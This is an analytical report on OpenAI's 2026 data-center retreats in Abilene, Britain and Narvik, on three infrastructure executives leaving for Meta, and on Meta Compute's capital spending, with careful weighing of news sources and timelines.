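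OpenAI had previously organized the teams by project, and one of them was responsible for its plans to build its own data centers. The new groups correspond to the work of a large tenant, which specifies what it needs, negotiates for it, and then checks that the landlord delivers. Saddock replaced Keith Heyde, who had publicly advocated self-built data centers and left OpenAI shortly before the reorganization.

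Katti presented the change as a sign of growth. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026), he said his team had built "a powerful ecosystem across clouds, chips, and infrastructure" to meet fast-moving demand.

Of the three men who left in April, Deep News names only Hoeschele. Shamez Hemani's work on compute strategy and business development probably fit best in Hoeschele's group, but that is a guess based on his job description. There is even less evidence about where Anuj Saharan fit. The reorganization had been public for just over three weeks when The Information reported that all three had left or were about to.

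### The Abilene expansion

On March 6, 2026, ten days before the news of the reorganization, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas (reprinted in full in Insurance Journal, 2026). Oracle, OpenAI and the developer, Crusoe, had been in talks since mid-2025 to expand the site from 1.2 GW to about 2.0 GW.

Other accounts put the expansion at 600 MW, not 800 MW. Oracle and OpenAI gave the 600 MW figure when they made the idea public in September 2025, according to w.media's *Did Oracle and OpenAI scrap Texas data center expansion plans?*. The plan may have grown during the talks, or the two figures may measure different things, since data-center companies sometimes state the power that reaches the computers and sometimes the power the whole site draws, including cooling.

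The original eight buildings were not affected. Two were already running, but the timetable for the other six seems to have slipped. Tom's Hardware gave mid-2026 as their completion date, while *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story from late March, gave the end of the year.

The reason the expansion failed is disputed. Bloomberg's unnamed sources blamed financing and OpenAI's repeated changes to its forecasts of how much capacity it would need. They also described tension between Oracle and Crusoe. Earlier in the year, winter weather had damaged some of the liquid-cooling machinery, and buildings at the site were offline for days. Both companies said their relationship was strong.

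The Decoder gives a more technical reason. It reports that Oracle wanted OpenAI to take more buildings, but the extra power would not be available for at least a year, and OpenAI preferred to put Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, in a different data center. The Decoder mentions six more buildings, which is hard to reconcile with the two now in the expansion. It may have confused them with the six unfinished buildings of the original campus.

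Later evidence supports the point about power. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the site with satellite images and regulatory filings, expects the first of the two buildings to open in September 2027 and the second that November (*Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, updated July 2026). OpenAI was aiming to have its first gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips in the second half of 2026, so the expansion would have come a year too late. Access to newer chips is a weaker explanation, because Epoch AI expects the new buildings to hold Rubin chips too, and OpenAI could have had them in Abilene if it had been willing to wait.

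Katti responded for OpenAI in a social media post after Bloomberg's story, writing that the company had considered expanding the Abilene campus but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He added that OpenAI was developing more than half a dozen sites in several states, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin where the first steel beams had gone up that week. Oracle also disputed the impression of a retreat and said that its 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI was on track. Sources told Reuters that the 600 MW would go to other Stargate campuses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*.

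Katti's post is compatible with all of the other explanations. Katti confirmed that OpenAI turned the expansion down, which The Information also reported on March 9, dating the decision to several weeks earlier. But Katti didn't say why OpenAI preferred the other sites, and either cheaper financing or earlier power would be a good reason. It is hard to check from outside whether OpenAI added 600 MW elsewhere, because the other campuses were already part of its plans and neither company said which of them would become larger.

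Crusoe now needed another tenant, and Nvidia helped it look for one. Bloomberg's sources said that Nvidia wanted its own chips in the new buildings rather than those of its rival AMD. Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and began courting Meta, which discussed leasing the site. Meta declined to comment. Meta was considering the space OpenAI had just refused about a month before Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan reportedly chose to join Meta, but nothing published links the two events.

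Microsoft eventually took the site. On March 27, Crusoe announced that it would build two buildings for Microsoft next to the OpenAI campus, with a 900 MW power plant, compared with 350 MW for the existing plant. O'Brien puts the total for all ten buildings at 2.1 GW, slightly more than OpenAI and Oracle had discussed. Epoch AI estimates that the two new buildings will supply 672 MW to their computers and cost $25.5 billion, including the chips. As of July 2026, none of that capacity was running.

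### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on September 16, 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. Its partners were Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds data centers and rents out the AI chips in them. The project was meant to provide "sovereign" computing, with OpenAI's models running on machines in Britain for customers who need this for legal or security reasons, such as public services, banks and national security agencies.

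OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) named one site, Cobalt Park in the north-east of England, and said there would be others. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* placed the affected sites in North Tyneside and Blyth, Northumberland, both in a zone the government had set aside for AI development.

The wording about chips committed OpenAI to very little. OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, and the number might grow to 31,000 over time. Offtake is an energy industry term for an agreement to buy what a facility produces.

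The project was also small by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI did not state its size in megawatts, but the company's Norwegian project, described below, allowed 230 MW for 100,000 chips, or 2.3 kW each. At that rate, the 8,000 chips in the first stage would need about 18 MW, and 31,000 chips would need about 71 MW. OpenAI had about 1,900 MW in operation at the end of 2025, so the first stage would have added around 1%. The project mattered much more to the British government, which had made it part of a national AI plan, than to OpenAI's supply of compute.

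On April 9, 2026, the same day The Information reported the three departures, OpenAI said it was pausing Stargate UK. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, but it gave no date.

OpenAI did not say which regulation it meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) and Computer Weekly both point to copyright, specifically the unresolved question of how far AI companies may train their models on protected works. That would be an odd reason to stop this project, since OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place to run finished models, not train new ones. Energy costs are a more direct concern because they continue for as long as a data center operates.

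Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, rejected both reasons. He told the Financial Times that only "the financing environment for OpenAI" had changed since the commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. His argument has some force, because OpenAI knew that British electricity was expensive when it announced the project. Bloomberg also connected the pause with an effort to limit spending before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

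Narayan had an interest, though, because the government had promoted Stargate UK and had to answer for British energy policy. "Only" may also be too strong. Quinn, in *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK*, wrote of soaring energy costs, and if they did rise over those months, OpenAI's finances were not the only thing that had changed. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, as Quartz (2026) reported, so it could easily afford a first stage of 8,000 chips. A likelier financial explanation than a shortage of cash is that OpenAI had become choosier about long commitments.

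Citing Bloomberg, ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* said that Google would rent the capacity OpenAI had left open. But Knobloch's *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway* summarizes the same Bloomberg report as being about a separate Nscale data center in West London. Cobalt Park is near Newcastle, some 250 miles away.

In July 2026 the Guardian raised doubts about how far the project had ever advanced. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement. The evidence included a reply to a freedom of information request, which, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's apparent failure to visit key site raises questions over UK investment*, suggests that neither OpenAI nor Nscale ever met the local authorities at Cobalt Park, while Nvidia seems to have visited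 in February 2026. This does not prove that nobody from OpenAI went there, because a company can look at a site without telling the council. But it fits the tentative language of the original announcement.

The Guardian also examined the £30 billion of investment that ministers had advertised for the area. Of that, £10 billion was from Blackstone, an American investment firm, for a different data center. The other £20 billion was an estimate of what the site would need, and no partner had committed the money.

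OpenAI does not appear to have either restarted Stargate UK or formally canceled it by early December 2026. In October, Microsoft withdrew from another Nscale project in Britain, a planned £2 billion data center in Loughton, north-east of London, where it had agreed the year before to lease capacity (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). The site's grid connection had slipped to the 2030s (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026). Loughton was never part of Stargate UK, and its problem was access to power rather than the price. But Microsoft is not short of money, so its withdrawal suggests that British electricity supply is a real obstacle for data centers and not just OpenAI's excuse.

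### Narvik, Norway

On July 31, 2025, OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced Stargate Norway, planned for a site in Narvik, a town north of the Arctic Circle. Narvik's main attraction was its plentiful, cheap hydropower. Nscale (2025) set out a first stage of 230 MW, a possible further 290 MW, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker were to own the site in equal shares. OpenAI's role was again loosely defined. *Introducing Stargate Norway* says that OpenAI "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker".

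OpenAI wanted roughly half of the 230 MW, a source told CNBC, but it and Nscale never agreed on terms. In mid-April 2026, Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 Vera Rubin chips at Narvik, starting in 2027. Microsoft enlarged its own contract to include capacity that Nscale had been holding for OpenAI. It already had a $6.2 billion commitment at the site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had no lease there, although many headlines said that Microsoft had taken over OpenAI's data center or its lease.

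OpenAI said it still intended to use computers in Norway but would get them through Microsoft. Quartz reports that OpenAI considered this a better use of money it had already committed under its $250 billion Azure contract. If the Norwegian capacity cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), renting it from Nscale would add that amount to what OpenAI had already promised Microsoft, while renting the same machines through Azure would count toward the $250 billion. Microsoft presumably charges more than Nscale would have, but OpenAI takes on no new debt-like obligation.

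The arrangement also suits Nscale because lenders trust Microsoft to pay the rent, as they trusted Oracle in Texas. One person involved in Stargate projects told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft to OpenAI as a tenant because "they are more creditworthy".

It is unclear how firm OpenAI's plan was. Its spokesperson told CNBC and ITPro that the company was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway". According to Knobloch, Bloomberg got the more guarded answer that OpenAI was still examining an agreement for capacity there. Microsoft spoke of serving its customers across Europe and did not publicly say the chips were reserved for OpenAI.

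As in Britain, OpenAI did not sign at Narvik, though it had praised the site for its clean and affordable energy. ITPro asked whether regulation and energy prices had played a part in Norway, and OpenAI declined to comment. Reluctance to take on more long-term commitments can explain both cases, while high energy costs can't, so Narvik gives Narayan's argument some support.

### Canceled, paused or moved

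News reports in March and April often grouped the three projects together as cancellations, but their outcomes differ.

| Project | What OpenAI had before | Outcome | OpenAI's use of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene expansion, 600 to 800 MW | Talks, with no final lease | Canceled by OpenAI; Microsoft is the new tenant | None announced |
| Stargate UK, 8,000 chips at first | A plan to "explore" renting | Paused on April 9, 2026, with no known restart | None |
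| Narvik, about 115 MW | Talks, with no contract | Microsoft rents the capacity | Intended, through Azure |

Narvik is the only project that moved to another company while OpenAI still intended to use it. Katti claims that OpenAI moved its demand from Abilene to other sites, which is different from keeping access to Abilene.

OpenAI had no signed lease in any of the three places, so it lost no operational capacity and probably little or no committed capacity. The projects totaled less than 1 GW, compared with the roughly 7.5 GW OpenAI had secured through Stargate by the end of 2025. Its reputation suffered more. A person familiar with Microsoft's decision told the Financial Times that some partners felt "let down and misled by OpenAI". Under the March reorganization, Hoeschele's group was largely responsible for keeping such partners content, and he had left by April 9.

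## The departures and how they were reported, April 9 to 11, 2026

Anissa Gardizy, whose March report had made OpenAI's reorganization public, broke the news of the departures in The Information on Thursday, April 9. One person told the publication that Hoeschele had already left. Two other people said that Hemani and Saharan had announced their departures to colleagues and would leave within days.

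The story therefore had at least three sources, all unnamed. The Information says they had direct knowledge, which in American journalism usually means that they witnessed or took part in the events. An announcement to colleagues is also easier to check than most inside information, because many people hear it. The reports of the departures were well supported from the first day, and nobody seems to have disputed them since.

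The headline called the exits the "latest shakeup" to OpenAI's data center strategy, which links them to the dropped projects and new managers of the preceding months. That link is the newsroom's interpretation, since the article's opening cites its sources only for who was leaving and when.

### The "new company"

Gardizy also wrote on X that the three planned to join "a new company together", which could mean a newly founded company or just a new employer. Several outlets assumed the first meaning and reported that the three were going to a startup.

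It was reasonable on Thursday to guess that the three were leaving for a startup, because people who leave an AI company as a group often start another one, as Anthropic's founders did. But Meta was founded in 2004, so if Bloomberg's Friday report was right, Gardizy's phrase meant only that the three were changing employers together. Nothing published since suggests that the startup existed.

### Bloomberg's report on Meta

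Bloomberg Law's version of the Bloomberg story is time-stamped 1:04 a.m. UTC on Saturday, April 11, which was 9:04 p.m. on Friday in New York. This is why some accounts date the news to April 10 and others to April 11. The headline ends with a 1 in brackets, which Bloomberg usually uses to mark a story it has updated once, so a first version probably appeared earlier on Friday.

Bloomberg cited its own unnamed sources, "people familiar with the matter", for the move to Meta and credited The Information for the departures from OpenAI. It slightly simplified The Information's report, writing that The Information had said all three "had left OpenAI" when the original article said so only of Hoeschele.

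Dozens of articles can repeat one such report without adding any evidence. Outlook Business, for example, credits "ET", presumably the Economic Times, an Indian newspaper. Hoodline's *Bay Area AI Arms Race Heats Up as OpenAI Stargate Bosses Defect* (2026) credits a reprint in Business Standard, another Indian newspaper. Hoodline, a local news site that labels the article as AI-assisted, also says The Information outlined the three men's new roles at Meta. It seems to have mixed up the two reports, since Bloomberg credits The Information only with the departures, and Gardizy's post did not name the new employer.

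Meta had introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on Wednesday of the same week, and OpenAI paused Stargate UK on Thursday. Many headlines combined these events with the departures into a single story in which Meta was speeding up and OpenAI was slowing down. The events happened within three days of each other, but a model launch takes many months of preparation and is not evidence of why three people changed jobs.

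### What the companies said

OpenAI had commented by the time of Bloomberg's story, or very soon after, although some secondary coverage says it made no comment. *Three senior OpenAI infrastructure executives join Meta* (2026), on the Indian trade site Indiantelevision.com, is probably the fullest paraphrase of Bloomberg's story and follows its opening almost sentence by sentence. It says that OpenAI was "grateful for the contributions of the three employees" and remained focused on hiring for its infrastructure plans.

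The article then notes that OpenAI had recently brought in Sachin Katti from Intel to lead its industrial compute work. Katti had been there for five months, so "recently" is a little generous. It is unclear whether OpenAI pointed to him or the reporters added him as background. Mentioning him makes sense as a reply to the news, though, because it shows suppliers and investors that somebody is still in charge.

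By thanking the three, OpenAI effectively confirmed on the record that they were leaving. Its statement doesn't confirm where they were going or give a reason. Hoodline adds that OpenAI was moving toward cloud partnerships and more disciplined spending, but it attributes this loosely to "OpenAI and several outlets", so the wording may not be the company's.

Hoodline and the Indian article both say that Meta declined to comment. The Indian article says that Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan also declined, while Hoodline says that they did not respond. "Declined" is somewhat better supported, because the Indian article keeps closer to Bloomberg's text and Hoodline makes at least one mistake about sourcing elsewhere. Both could also be right, if Hoodline used Bloomberg's original story and the Indian article used a version updated after the three men declined to comment.

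The difference between declining to comment and not responding matters only slightly. People who decline have received the question and passed up a chance to deny the story, while people who don't respond may never have seen it. Either way, the three did not confirm or explain the move.

### Their jobs at Meta

Better evidence that the three went to Meta came on July 9, when SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, published *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), a long assessment of Meta's AI work. It lists "Pete Hoeschele, Anuj Saharan, Shamez Hemani" among the people Meta hired away from competitors, and dates the hires to April. According to the report, one of the three had already quit.

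Kan and colleagues do not cite a source for any of this. Some of it could come from Bloomberg, but the resignation happened after Bloomberg's report, so SemiAnalysis seems to have had its own information about the group. It does not name the person who quit. Any account that describes all three as working at Meta after July 2026 is probably out of date.

Where they worked within Meta is less certain. The headline of the Outlook Business article places them in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division under Alexandr Wang that develops Meta's models. Hoodline says they would help build a new compute organization, concerned with data centers and suppliers, that would "sit alongside" the Labs. Hoodline's version fits what the three did at OpenAI, and Meta had set up an organization called Meta Compute in January. That does not confirm Hoodline's version, because anyone who knew about the new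 organization and the hires, including an AI writing tool, could have inferred the connection without any reporting.

SemiAnalysis gives Hoodline's version some independent support. It attributes the resignation to cultural problems in Meta's "infrastructure org", which implies that at least this person worked in infrastructure. It also describes the three hires as "in the same vein" right after mentioning Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser. Meta hired her as president and vice chairman to help expand its computing capacity. A job in infrastructure or compute is therefore more likely than one in the Labs.

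If Outlook Business' headline is wrong, the error probably came from a misreading of the spending plans. *Three senior OpenAI infrastructure executives join Meta* mentions the Labs only as something that Meta's spending was meant to support, and a hurried headline writer could easily have mistaken the Labs for the executives' employer. The distinction matters less in practice than it sounds, because people who arrange data centers for Meta's models serve the Labs regardless of who manages them.

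As of early December 2026, neither Meta nor any of the three appears to have disclosed a job title, manager or start date. Descriptions such as "head of data-center partnerships at Meta" are guesses based on their old jobs.

The resignation should also be interpreted with caution. *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026), a second SemiAnalysis article published two weeks later, says that Meta cuts the lowest-rated 10% to 15% of employees in every six-month review, which pushes people toward quick, visible projects. It also says that supply chain teams have little influence over engineering teams, and that suppliers lose confidence when Meta cancels designs it had chosen. Someone whose job was to keep suppliers' trust might well find this frustrating.

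Ma and colleagues do not mention Hoeschele, Hemani or Saharan, and most of their examples concern chips and servers, not land, power or leases. The review system can't have had much direct effect on the person who quit, because they joined in April and had left by July 9, before completing six months. Even if this person left Meta because of its culture, that would not explain why anyone left OpenAI.

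### Did their work at OpenAI shrink?

One of several reasons commentators have given for the move is that OpenAI gave up on owning data centers, which left the Stargate team with less to do. By March 2026 the joint venture had stalled, OpenAI was only a tenant in Milam County, and Hoeschele's group handled only partnerships.

The three mostly seem to have worked on strategy and deals, which weakens this explanation. Hoeschele worked for OpenAI, which needed more contracts once it had decided to rent. He did not lead the joint venture, although Oladimeji (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* that he "led the Stargate joint venture", which would make its collapse a personal loss.

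Hoeschele's position became more prominent in the months after OpenAI paused its plans to build data centers, which it had done by July 2025. That September, OpenAI made industrial compute a formal team with Hoeschele in charge. In late October, it announced a site in Michigan that another company, Related Digital, would develop. Hoeschele gave the public statement as vice president of industrial computing, according to CEO Insights India. In August 2026, OpenAI was also still advertising jobs in compute business development, Hemani's field.

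The explanation fits Keith Heyde much better. He advocated self-built data centers and left shortly before the reorganization. None of the three is on record as wanting OpenAI to own its buildings, although unnamed members of the Stargate team did negotiate for ownership in Japan.

A narrower version is more plausible, at least for Hoeschele. He had lost rank and some of his responsibilities, which people can mind a great deal. There is no public evidence that Hemani's or Saharan's duties changed.

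### Did Meta offer more money or a larger task?

Meta could afford to hire them. The company expected capital expenditure of up to $135 billion in 2026. Kan and colleagues report that it had offered leading AI researchers and engineers pay packages of several hundred million dollars, and sometimes more than $1 billion.

Nobody has published what Meta offered Hoeschele, Hemani or Saharan. Meta's famous pay packages went mainly to people who develop models, so they don't show that it paid deal-makers on the same scale. The three probably got some increase, because an employee who leaves usually gives up shares that have not yet vested (become the employee's property), and the new employer has to make up for them. Almost any move between large technology companies can therefore depend on money even when money isn't the reason for it.

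Ruoming Pang's case shows that high pay doesn't always keep researchers. Meta hired Pang, an AI researcher at Apple, in July 2025 with a package reportedly worth more than $200 million over several years if he met certain milestones. He ran AI infrastructure at the Superintelligence Labs and then left for OpenAI, which had pursued him for months, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*. Before leaving, he reportedly told colleagues that he was happy at Meta. His case also shows that people were moving in both directions, which makes it harder to read the April move as a judgment on OpenAI.

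The appeal of the work itself is harder to judge. Meta mostly builds and runs its own data centers, so people who wanted to work for an owner could do so there. It also pays for them largely from advertising income, while OpenAI's compute team had to persuade lenders and landlords that OpenAI could pay. An experienced negotiator might find Meta's position much more comfortable. But both jobs were large. OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, an average of roughly $120 billion a year from 2026. That is close to Meta's 2026 budget, although Meta's total includes more than AI and its spending was due to keep growing.

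All three went to the same employer, which gives this explanation some support. They might have gone to different companies if they had simply had enough of OpenAI. A joint move suggests either that Meta recruited them as a group or that one of them brought the others along. Companies hire groups because colleagues who already work well together save a new organization months, and these three would also bring the same supplier relationships.

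### Did they disagree with the new management?

The evidence for friction is that Hoeschele had to report to Katti instead of Brockman. When Katti left Intel, Tom's Hardware described his new job as building out OpenAI's compute infrastructure, which overlapped heavily with the work Hoeschele and others had been doing. Experienced managers often leave when a company puts an outsider above them.

No news organization appears to have reported a quarrel or that Hoeschele wanted Katti's job. OpenAI's thanks are weak evidence of good relations, because companies routinely thank people they are glad to lose.

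Chris Malone went through the same change of boss as the three leaders and ended up sharing the leadership of the design group. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* (2026) says that OpenAI had "essentially dismantled his job across three different executives". Yet Malone stayed until August, which suggests that a new boss and a smaller job weren't enough to make people leave at once. The comparison isn't exact, since Malone may have had fewer offers or more shares about to vest.

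Katti gave up the compute job in October and stayed on as an adviser, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive*. The published accounts do not link this change to the three departures in April, and it is weak evidence that Katti's leadership drove people away.

### Did they leave because of the stock listing?

OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public. According to CEO Insights India, Reuters reported in October 2025 that the listing might value the company at up to $1 trillion. In *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures*, an August article in the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes, Hess (2026) expected the listing in 2027 and discussed that summer's departures alongside it. Hess took the departures as a sign that even companies offering large pay packages struggle to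 keep people.

An upcoming stock market listing can encourage employees to leave or to stay, depending on how much of their stock has vested. For example, an employee with a hypothetical $10 million share grant that vests evenly over four years would have $7.5 million vested after three. An employee who left then would usually keep those vested shares, including any later rise in their value, and forfeit the other $2.5 million. The listing would give this employee little reason to wait beyond the unvested shares.

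Hoeschele had been at OpenAI for at least three years, so most of any early grant had probably vested, though he may have received later grants. Hemani may have arrived later, which would leave him with more unvested equity to lose. OpenAI's terms for the three are not public.

The possible gain from the listing was also modest by industry standards. Investors had just valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a listing at $1 trillion would have raised the value of existing shares by about 17%, before accounting for any new shares issued in between. Meta's shares already trade publicly, and its employees can normally sell them as they vest, which could make its offer more attractive to someone who wanted certainty.

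Still, these incentives applied to thousands of OpenAI employees, most of whom stayed. The listing may have made it easier for the three to leave, but it can't explain why these three left together or why in April.

### What the order of events can settle

A cause has to come before its effect, so the dates could in principle rule out some explanations. Here they rule out very little.

| Possible reason | Event behind it | Time before April 9, 2026 |
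|---|---|---|
| Less work at OpenAI | Pause in plans to own data centers, by July 2025 | About nine months |
| Less work at OpenAI | Terms for the Milam County site, January 9, 2026 | Three months |
| A larger task at Meta | Creation of Meta Compute, January 2026 | About three months |
| New management | Katti's hiring, November 10, 2025 | Five months |
| New management | Reorganization, reported March 16, 2026 | 24 days |
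| The stock listing | First reports of preparations, October 2025 | Over five months |

The nine-month gap counts somewhat against the idea that the three left because OpenAI stopped planning to own data centers, unless they were waiting to see what happened in Milam County. The short gap after the reorganization is weaker evidence than it seems that the reorganization prompted them to leave, because senior hires often take months to negotiate, and hiring three at once would probably be no quicker. If Meta approached them in January or February, they may have been close to an agreement before OpenAI announced its new structure. OpenAI might even have taken their likely departure into account when it planned that structure, although nothing published suggests so.

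The date of the first serious conversation with Meta is unknown. If that conversation took place before November 2025, Katti's arrival could not have started the process. The reorganization would be a much more likely cause if the conversation took place after the middle of March.

OpenAI's announcement of the Stargate UK pause came too late to have influenced the departures, though several articles mention the two together, which can make the departures look like a response. OpenAI announced the pause on April 9, the same day The Information reported the departures. By then, Hoeschele had already left OpenAI, and Hemani and Saharan had already told their colleagues they were leaving. They may still have known beforehand that the British project was in trouble.

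## Meta's data-center program before and after the hires

Meta reorganized its data-center work three months before Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan left OpenAI. On January 12, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the new organization, Meta Compute, on Threads. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg announces new 'Meta Compute' initiative* quotes his goal of building "tens of gigawatts this decade, and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time". Even 20 GW, the minimum for "tens", is twice what OpenAI and its partners set out to secure for Stargate. Nobody has confirmed that the three joined Meta Compute, but it is the most likely place for people with their experience.

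### Who runs Meta Compute

Zuckerberg divided the work among three executives. SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms creates new organization to lead its AI infrastructure buildout* (2026) describes their duties most fully.

- **Santosh Janardhan**, who already ran Meta's infrastructure, kept the technical side. That includes system architecture, software, Meta's own chips, and the construction and daily operation of its data centers.
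- **Daniel Gross** got a new group for long-term capacity strategy, supplier partnerships, industry analysis, planning and business modeling. Meta had hired Gross in the summer of 2025 from Safe Superintelligence, a startup he founded with OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.
- **Dina Powell McCormick**, Meta's new president and vice chairman, was to work with governments and state investment funds to build and finance the infrastructure.

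This separates the people who run data centers from those who decide how many Meta will need in several years. An operations team under pressure to open next month's building has little time to plan that far ahead, and both overestimating and underestimating the need are expensive.

Some observers wondered why Meta, already one of the world's largest builders of data centers, needed a new organization. The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the announcement "kind of a head scratcher" and concluded that it was a message to investors and employees. *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Lane Dilg, OpenAI's former head of infrastructure policy, who took it more seriously and said Meta was starting to treat infrastructure as "an investment portfolio rather than simply a cost center". On that view, chips and power contracts are assets whose value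 can rise or fall, and Meta needs people who can judge when to buy them.

### Where the three might fit

The table compares the published duties at Meta Compute with the three men's known work at OpenAI. The last column is inferred.

| Task at Meta | Executive | Closest known work at OpenAI | Inferred match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier partnerships | Gross | Hoeschele's group looked after the cloud and chip contracts | Close |
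| Long-term capacity strategy and business modeling | Gross | Hemani worked on compute strategy and business development | Close |
| Government partnerships and financing | Powell McCormick | OpenAI's compute team dealt with banks and utilities | Partial |
| Chips, software, construction and operation | Janardhan | Mostly the work of other managers | Weak |

Too little is known about Saharan to place him in any row. The other two fit best in Gross's group, which was new and hiring. According to Goldman, Gross wrote on X that he was looking for people with backgrounds including supply chains, commodities, semiconductors, energy and Excel. OpenAI asked for a similar mix in its ads for compute deal-makers.

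Gross also needed someone with experience of gigawatt-scale sites. His best-known computing project before Meta was the Andromeda Cluster, which he built with the investor Nat Friedman for the startups they had backed. It has more than 4,000 AI chips, while a gigawatt site holds several hundred thousand. Hoeschele was one of very few people who had ever negotiated for a site that size.

SemiAnalysis connected one man's resignation with the "infrastructure org," which is slight evidence to the contrary. That term could mean Meta Compute as a whole or Janardhan's engineering organization, which is much older and larger than Gross's group.

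### The $135 billion figure

In results published on January 28, Meta (2026) said it expected capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. People often cite the top of that range as Meta's AI budget for the year, but the range covers the whole company. Meta attributed the growth in spending to its Superintelligence Labs and its "core business", meaning Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, and did not say how much each would get.

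The capital expenditure figure is an imprecise measure of AI spending because it includes ordinary servers and excludes capacity that Meta rents from cloud companies, which is an operating expense. Meta listed such rent among the main reasons its total expenses would rise to between $162 billion and $169 billion. The figure presumably also excludes money that outside investors put into jointly owned data centers.

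Meta raised the range with its first-quarter results in April (Meta, 2026), narrowed it in July (Meta, 2026), and changed it again in October (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

| Results | Expected capital expenditure for 2026 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | $115–135 billion | $125 billion |
| Late April | $125–145 billion | $135 billion |
| July 29 | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion |
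| October 21 | $135–145 billion | $140 billion |

By October, then, the January maximum had become the minimum. The midpoint is almost double the $72.2 billion that Meta spent in 2025.

Meta made its largest revision, a $10 billion increase, a few weeks after the three left OpenAI. WTOP's *Meta beats revenue expectations boosts capital spending forecast for 2026* (2026) reported that Meta attributed the increase to higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent", additional data center costs. So most of the increase bought no extra capacity, though its timing might suggest that Meta enlarged its plans once it had the people to carry them out. Investors disliked the increase, and the shares fell more than 6% the evening Meta announced it.

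Meta will have to speed up its spending to reach even the bottom of its latest capital expenditure range. It spent about $51 billion in the first half of the year and $34.9 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $86 billion in nine months, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the fourth quarter. The lower amount is 40% more than Meta spent in the third quarter and more than two-thirds of its capital expenditure for all of 2025.

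Zuckerberg has said that Meta will spend $600 billion by 2028, which Engadget describes as covering AI infrastructure and jobs. OpenAI reportedly told investors it would spend the same amount on compute through 2030, but the two figures are unrelated.

### Paying from cash flow

Meta started from a much stronger financial position than OpenAI. In 2025 its operations produced $115.8 billion in cash, nearly nine times OpenAI's reported revenue for the year. After all capital expenditure, Meta had $43.6 billion left in free cash flow. It could pay for most of what it wanted without depending on lenders as OpenAI did.

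The value of Meta's property and equipment, after depreciation, also rose, from $121 billion at the end of 2024 to $226 billion in June 2026. An owner can redesign a site when its needs change, as Meta did in Ohio, without asking a landlord, but it has to keep paying for the site even if the expected demand never comes.

The contrast with OpenAI is limited, however, because Meta shares ownership of some of its largest projects. In October 2025 it announced that its biggest campus, Hyperion in Louisiana, would belong to a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl (Meta, 2025). Meta manages the construction and the property. Blue Owl reportedly also invested in Oracle's New Mexico site for OpenAI, so Meta and OpenAI were drawing on some of the same investors. In July 2026 Meta announced a similar venture with BlackRock for a data center in El Paso, Texas.

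Meta has also borrowed, raising about $30 billion of long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025 and another $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its long-term debt nearly tripled in 18 months, from $28.8 billion to $83.7 billion. In June 2026, Meta held about $90 billion in cash and securities, enough to repay all of that debt.

### Negative free cash flow and the stock sale

Gerut reports that Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $2.1 billion in the third.

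Meta also had large legal costs in the third quarter, including an August settlement of about $10 billion with state attorneys general over young people's safety. These reduced its reported profit but do not explain the fall in free cash flow. Meta's operations produced about $32.8 billion in cash that quarter (free cash flow plus capital expenditure), up from $30 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow fell because data-center spending pushed capital expenditure up by $15.5 billion over the same period.

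Free cash flow could be considerably worse in the fourth quarter. If operations again produced $32.8 billion, Meta's forecast spending would push free cash flow to between minus $16 billion and minus $26 billion. The actual result will probably be better, because advertisers spend more before Christmas and Meta expects revenue of at least $73 billion, up from $64.6 billion in the third quarter.

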